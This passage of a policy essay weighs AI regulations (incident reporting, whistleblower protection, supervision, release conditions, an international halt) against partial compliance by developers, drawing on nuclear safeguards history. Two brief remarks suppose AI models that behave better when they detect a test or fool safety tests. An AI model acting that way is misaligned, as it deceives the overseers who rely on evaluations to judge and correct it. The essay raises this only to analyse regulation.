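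The regulator in the earlier example costs 2, prevents harm worth 1.5 and has 0.2 more expressive value than a free resolution, which leaves a loss of 0.3. If it also adds 0.5 by improving the prospects for later rules, it has a surplus of 0.2 and passes the first half of the test. But if a law that only required developers to report incidents cost 0.3, prevented harm worth 0.6, and added 0.1 in expressive value and 0.3 by strengthening later rules, its surplus would be 0.7. It would be the better choice, even though it would prevent less than half as much harm. If parliament could adopt both, it would need to ask what the regulator adds to the reporting law.

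Nobody knows these quantities well for AI. Legislators whose estimates of the harm from a catastrophe differ tenfold will also disagree about whether an expensive rule is worth having. They may still agree about what share of a rule's benefit would remain if a developer disobeyed it, because that depends mainly on how the rule works.

### Publication and incident reporting

A developer can disobey a reporting rule by filing late, filing an empty report, or deciding that an event was too minor to count. If it hides an incident, it looks the same as a developer that had none.

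The first few companies to obey a reporting rule provide most of its benefit. Developers build similar models by similar methods, so a danger that one company finds in its own model is often a sign of danger in the others. Suppose all five developers' models have the same dangerous ability, and each company's tests have an even chance of revealing it. If all five test and report, the government has a 97 per cent chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of learning of the danger. If four do, the chance is 94 per cent, and if only two do, it is still 75 per cent.

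But if only the most advanced model has the ability and its developer doesn't report, the other four companies' reports won't reveal it until one of them catches up. Although those reports still inform the public about much else, the leader's report is the hardest to replace.

One way to get developers to disclose information is to involve their customers. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a national register of the most advanced models. Developers would confidentially tell the government how large a model is, what data they trained it on, how they tested it and what they know about its risks. They would not have to meet any safety standard. Commercial buyers would face penalties if they failed to check that a model was on the register, much as employers must check that a new worker has the right to work. A leading developer that refused to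 register would therefore lose business even if the regulator never took it to court. However, checks by buyers would not cover a model that a developer keeps for its own use.

The AI safety writer Michael Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, expects little from either kind of disclosure. He calls compulsory safety frameworks a minor win, since most frontier companies already publish one, and he thinks incident reporting relies too much on luck, because there may be no incident before it is too late. He has a point about frameworks, but the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the sort of early incident he doubts we can count on. California's law would have required a report of it if legislators had not defined incidents so narrowly, and a better definition would add almost no burden. Reporting rules therefore pass the test easily, as long as someone competent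 reads the reports and nobody presents them as proof of safety.

### Protection for whistleblowers

A law that protects employees who report dangers is useful mainly when a company is breaking some other rule. The company can break this law too by dismissing the employee on a pretext or making departing staff sign agreements that deter them from speaking out.

Within a company, the benefit does not require many people to use the law, since one well-informed employee may be enough. Suppose 40 people know that their employer has falsified a test, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55 per cent. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 5 per cent, the total rises to 87 per cent. (In reality people watch what their colleagues do, so their choices aren't independent, and a whole team may keep quiet together.)

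Each company that obeys a whistleblower protection law adds a benefit that is roughly independent of whether other companies obey, because employees know most about their own employer. If the leading developer defies the law, its staff will be more afraid to speak, but they don't need a regulator to notice the breach, since a dismissed engineer knows what happened to her and can sue. By retaliating, the company also gives a grievance to someone who already knows what it wanted to hide.

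This protection has small drawbacks. Some complaints will be mistaken or malicious, and a careless disclosure could reveal trade secrets or dangerous technical details, so the law should direct the most sensitive reports to an official who can receive them safely. It should also cover contractors, whom California's legislators left out. Dickens calls whistleblower protection a "free win" but expects it to have only a small effect on the risk of extinction. That expectation seems reasonable, because employees can report only the dangers they notice, and fewer people will be able to notice them if AI systems take over more of a company's research.

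### Outside audits and continuous supervision

Whereas an auditor examines a company at intervals, a supervisor has a standing right to see its documents, question its staff and decide what to investigate. This kind of supervision is most developed in banking. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Similar teams for five AI developers would need at most 100 staff, which a rich country could easily afford if it could recruit them.

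Wills (2025) argues in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* that governments should use supervision only where no other form of regulation would achieve the aim, the aim matters enough to justify giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could succeed. He thinks frontier AI meets these conditions. Wills is right to worry that supervisors who spend years with one company may come to share its outlook or hope to work there. To guard against this, agencies can rotate staff and make them wait before joining a company they supervised.

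Companies disobey supervisors mostly by controlling what the supervisors see. Banks forbid their staff to discuss work on private messaging services, partly so that work messages stay where supervisors can read them later, but nobody can prevent private conversations in person. An AI developer could give inspectors a different version of a model from the one it uses, or the model itself might behave better when it detects a test.

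The benefit of supervision is roughly proportional to the share of the risk that supervisors cover, as in the example of five developers with small, separate chances of causing a catastrophe. If the leading developer accounts for half the risk and refuses to admit supervisors, about half the benefit is lost. A developer that admits inspectors and deceives them does more harm than one that openly refuses, because an open refusal at least lets the supervisor tell parliament and the public that it can no longer vouch for the company.

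How a law decides which companies to supervise also affects how easily they can escape supervision. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, criticise laws that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, beat many larger models at mathematics and programming, but it would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in SB 1047, California's vetoed bill. Companies could also dispute which computations count as training. Starting supervision when a developer finds a dangerous ability in its model would be no better, since the developer would then have a reason not to look for one.

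Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover companies above a certain size, such as those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Supervisors could then examine risks that no test of a single model would reveal, such as careless handling of secret algorithms or sabotage by an employee. A company would probably also find it harder to hide a billion dollars of spending than to keep one model just under a technical limit.

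Governments that lack expertise could license private regulators. Under a scheme that Hadfield developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the government would set the required outcomes, for example that a model should not make biological weapons easier to develop than existing tools do. Private regulators would work out the technical requirements and compete for developers, who would each choose a regulator. Developers would be tempted to choose the most lenient one, so the scheme needs a government willing to withdraw a regulator's licence. The scheme moves part of the compliance problem from developers to their regulators.

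### Conditions on training or release

Parliament could go further and ban developers from releasing a model that gives serious help with making a biological weapon until safeguards reliably block that help. A developer could evade the ban by testing half-heartedly, calling a public release an experiment, or moving abroad.

For everyday harms such as fraud, each company that obeys a release condition does some good even if others disobey. But a single disobedient developer can defeat a limit on a catastrophic capability, because a person who wants to make a weapon needs only one model that will help. The protection such a limit gives therefore depends on how soon the first disobedient developer acquires the capability.

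Suppose the leading developer reaches the dangerous level today, the others reach it after 4, 6, 9 and 12 months, and adequate safeguards will take 18 months to develop. If all five wait, the public gets 18 months of protection. If exactly one disobeys, compliance is 80 per cent whichever company it is, but the result varies enormously:

| Developer that disobeys | Months of protection | Share of the full benefit |
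|---|---|---|
| The last to reach the capability | 12 | 67% |
| The second to reach it | 4 | 22% |
| The leader | 0 | 0% |

The leader's obedience is therefore essential, though at first it may also be the easiest to get. A company four months ahead can wait almost four months without being overtaken. After that, waiting puts its lead at risk, and the regulator needs either penalties large enough to hold the leader back or confidence that the followers will wait too.

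The embankment comparison is too pessimistic about models that developers run on their own computers and sell access to. A court can order such a developer to stop, and the harm may be limited to what users did in the meantime. Hadfield suggests that suspending a model's registration could halt sales quickly, since buyers would have to check its status. But if a developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can copy them, and no later order will recall the copies. A regulator therefore has much more reason to require approval for publishing weights than for opening a service that it could later shut down.

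A rule can also fail when every developer obeys it. Dickens supports rules on protecting model weights from theft, but doubts that current computer security would stop a sophisticated attacker. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that dangerous behaviour may emerge during training, so a rule that applies only at release may come too late.

Safety conditions are therefore the hardest of these domestic rules to assess. They could prevent far more harm than reporting would, but they are also far more burdensome, because companies and their customers must wait for useful products. If parliament expects the leading developer to defy a limit on a catastrophic capability, imposing the limit would create much of that burden for very little protection. Spending money on enforcement against that company may do more good than spending it to raise compliance among the other four.

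### An international halt that some states refuse to join

Dickens would like a worldwide ban on developing superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, until someone can show it is safe. Some states might refuse to join, which would not break any promise, and others might join but keep developing it in secret.

The same reasoning about delay applies to countries. If the states outside the agreement are three years behind and cannot buy the necessary chips, a halt gives its members at least three years to work on safety. If one of those outside states has a leading developer, the halt may give members no extra time. It also leaves the most advanced work to a government that declined to stop.

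Even then, the halt would not necessarily increase the danger. In the example of five developers who each have a 2 per cent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 9.6 per cent. If four stopped completely and the fifth took over their customers and hurried, tripling its own risk, the total would still fall to 6 per cent that year. But the fifth developer would be alone at the frontier, and if its models grew more dangerous each year, the others would eventually have given up their influence over the technology without reducing the risk.

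States could reduce this danger by agreeing that the halt begins only when every country with a leading developer has joined. But each of those countries would then have a veto. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires 44 named countries to ratify it, and several have not, so it has never taken effect. A narrower condition that named only the states whose refusal would defeat the halt's purpose would be easier to meet.

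Export controls on chips might lengthen the time that outsiders need to catch up, so Dickens regards them as a benefit with almost no downside. A reader of his essay, alesziegler, replied that the controls do great damage to the prospects for international cooperation. This objection matters especially here because a halt needs the consent of the countries that the controls are meant to slow down.

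A halt would also need international inspectors, and the history of nuclear inspection suggests they could start with a limited role and gain a stronger one later.

### Building now in order to strengthen later

Supporters of a modest AI law often say that it will be useful when a crisis comes. An existing agency has staff who understand the industry, years of data and a legal right to ask questions. Legislators who suddenly want tougher rules can assign them to this agency instead of starting from nothing. Hadfield calls a register of models the "seed crystal" for any later regulator that the evidence shows is necessary.

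The value of this effect is the change in the chance of getting strong rules multiplied by what those rules would be worth, plus the value of any improvement in their quality. If a strong law would have a surplus of 10 and the reporting law in the earlier example made it 3 percentage points more likely, S would be 0.3.

Nuclear safeguards support the argument better than any other case. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they keep nuclear material to peaceful uses. For two decades its inspectors concentrated on the material and sites that governments declared. Iraq secretly pursued a weapons programme at other sites during the 1980s. Inspectors discovered it only in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council had given them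 access to any place and any person.

According to IAEA Bulletin's *Arms Control & Verification* (1997), the discovery led to reforms. In 1991 and 1992 the agency's board reaffirmed its right to inspect undeclared sites and arranged for governments to supply more information. In 1995 it allowed inspectors to arrive without notice and to test dust and other samples for traces of secret work. In May 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement under which states report much more about their nuclear industries and admit inspectors to many more places.

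The agency could make the earlier changes quickly because its safeguards agreements with states already allowed them. When governments drafted the standard agreement in the early 1970s, they rejected a proposal to confine inspections to material that a state had reported, but the agency had not used the power this left it. A parliament that expects to start cautiously with AI could likewise give the regulator broad powers to demand information and let it use only a few of them at first.

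The reforms soon made a difference. In 1992 the agency's chemical analysis showed that North Korea had understated how much plutonium it had separated, and satellite images suggested that it was hiding nuclear waste. In 1993 South Africa announced that it had built and dismantled nuclear weapons, seven of them according to SIPRI (2023), an institute that studies arms and conflict. The agency then added weapons specialists to a team already working there. With the government's cooperation, the team found no sign that anything remained undeclared.

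A strong institution doesn't always have to grow out of a weak one. In the spring of 1991 the Security Council created a Special Commission from scratch to help dismantle Iraq's weapons. A crisis can produce a new body quickly if governments agree and the offender has just lost a war, but an AI crisis might meet neither condition. Iraq also shows the danger of waiting for a failure to justify stronger powers. David Fischer, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought that without the war the agency might not have found Iraq's nuclear weapons programme until Iraq revealed a bomb.

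### What the stronger safeguards still cannot do

States are free to decline the Additional Protocol. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 47 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements did not have the protocol in force in June 2025. Even joining doesn't bring full assurance at once. Of the 137 states with both the protocol and a comprehensive agreement that the IAEA assessed for 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

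Inspectors can also detect a breach without being able to end it. North Korea refused the special inspection that the IAEA demanded in 1993, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Iran has kept inspectors out of the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran's highly enriched uranium was still unaccounted for in November 2026, and that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. The IAEA's board passed a resolution on the matter in June by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the board referred Iran to the Security Council in September. Russia and China then voted against putting the subject on the Council's agenda, according to Yeni Safak's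 *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

Safeguards have kept much of their value despite Iran. The agency told the Council that it had drawn conclusions about 179 states over the previous year. It can also estimate that more than 440 kilograms of Iranian uranium are unaccounted for, because inspectors measured the stock before they lost access. Other governments therefore know what to worry about, although they disagree about how to respond.

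Nuclear safeguards still work when some parties disobey, more so than rules on a widely shared AI capability would. One additional nuclear state is dangerous, but it doesn't give the bomb to everyone else, so each country that keeps its promise not to build one still reduces the danger. If a developer published a model that could guide amateurs through making a pathogen, the restraint of other developers would lose most of its value. Nuclear inspectors can also measure physical material, while AI developers can copy their models in hours. The nuclear case is therefore good evidence for building an inspectorate early, but weaker evidence that it could enforce a halt.

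### Rules that stayed weak

The nuclear safeguards system offers a small example of a weakness that lasted. Countries with very little nuclear material can sign a protocol that suspends most inspection duties. The original version excused them from giving the IAEA an initial report of their material and suspended the agency's right to check. The IAEA's board recognised this weakness in 2005 and approved a stricter text. Twenty years later, 86 states had the stricter version, but 13 still had the old one, and the IAEA now says it can no longer draw any safeguards conclusion about them. The change required each state's consent, and these states had little reason to hurry.

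The biological weapons treaty is a more serious example. It opened for signature in 1972 with no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after joining. Governments spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, and half a century after the treaty took effect it still had no inspectors. Evidence of the Soviet violation was not enough to strengthen the treaty. Unlike the nuclear treaty, it had no agency whose staff could propose reforms and no board that could adopt some of them without a new agreement.

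Weak rules can also disappear. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to tell the government when they were training very large models and to share the results of certain safety tests. Hadfield notes that the Trump administration repealed it in January 2025. A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order, and there had been little time for an agency or a body of practice to grow around this one.

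These cases suggest asking who would have to consent to a stronger rule. A legislature can strengthen its own statute by majority vote, so a domestic AI law is more likely to be strengthened than a treaty that every member must agree to amend. The chances improve further if the law creates an office whose staff will notice its failures and allows the regulator to tighten technical requirements without returning to parliament.

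### Weak rules now or strong rules instead

Dickens supports weak AI rules but thinks strong ones would be far better. In his view, weak rules can do little to directly reduce the danger that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone, because an AI capable of that could also fool the safety tests. They help mainly by exposing frightening behaviour and creating the monitoring that a later ban would need.

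Dickens doubts that weaker measures reliably lead to stronger ones. Psychologists use the term "foot-in-the-door effect" for people's tendency to grant a larger request after granting a small one. The most rigorous relevant study he found, by the psychologist Arthur Beaman and colleagues in 1983, combined earlier experiments and found mixed evidence, and the effect sometimes ran the other way. The experiments concern individuals, so even consistent results would be weak evidence about legislatures.

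Weak rules might instead cause what he calls regulation fatigue, in which politicians resist a new rule because they think the existing ones are enough. The reporting law in the earlier example had a surplus of 0.4 before counting any effect on later rules. If it made a strong law worth 10 less likely by 5 percentage points, S would be −0.5 and the reporting law would fail the test. A small political effect can outweigh the weak law's direct effects, and nobody can predict its direction with confidence.

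Fatigue seems more likely after some laws than others. Legislators who create an impressive-looking safety authority with no inspectors can plausibly tell voters that they have dealt with AI. They would find that harder to say about a law that only requires companies to report incidents, and each alarming report is an argument for doing more. California's experience fits this. The state passed laws on AI auditors within nine months of its disclosure law taking effect. But it did so soon after a very public attack, which might have produced those laws even without the disclosure law.

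The other objection is opportunity cost. Dickens thinks that campaigners would probably do more good by working for strong rules, especially if superintelligence may arrive soon. He adds that the opportunity cost is sometimes close to zero. Publicly supporting California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act took little time, and no stronger bill was competing with them. Parliament faces a similar problem, since it may be able to spare only a few hours of debate and a handful of skilled officials for AI in a given year.

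How persuasive this argument is depends on which dangers someone expects and how soon. Someone who expects superintelligence within three years, and thinks it would probably be fatal, should care mostly about whether a law could stop it. If the dangers instead grow over several decades but remain survivable, there is time to learn from weak rules and improve them. Dickens calls his arguments far from definitive and sympathizes with people who think weak rules matter more at present.

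Ball and Ramakrishnan give a different reason to begin modestly. They argue that the main task of regulation, at least for now, is to reduce uncertainty and disagreement about the risks. Strict standards would require legislators to settle technical questions that researchers still dispute. Hadfield likewise argues that a government can require developers to register their models without first deciding who is right about the danger. On this view, information is valuable whether it supports a strict rule or shows that one would be a mistake.

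Some opponents think even modest rules can come too soon. Ball and Ramakrishnan share part of this worry, especially about laws that regulate how people use AI. They criticise a 2025 Texas bill that would have required plans and impact assessments from businesses using AI in ways that affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. They argue that, read literally, it might have covered an employer that advertised a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Such a law could discourage thousands of firms from trying useful tools. Many firms would probably also ignore it, and a regulator with that many firms to watch could easily miss the few that might cause a catastrophe.

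Rules can also protect established companies from competition. If compliance costs every developer €5 million a year, it takes 0.025 per cent of turnover from a company with €20 billion and 10 per cent from one with €50 million. The spending threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest would exempt the smaller company. That is sensible for reporting and supervision, where missing a minor developer loses little. Exempting small companies from a limit on a catastrophic capability is riskier, because as the cost of building a given model falls, exempt companies will eventually be able to build what only the largest can build today.
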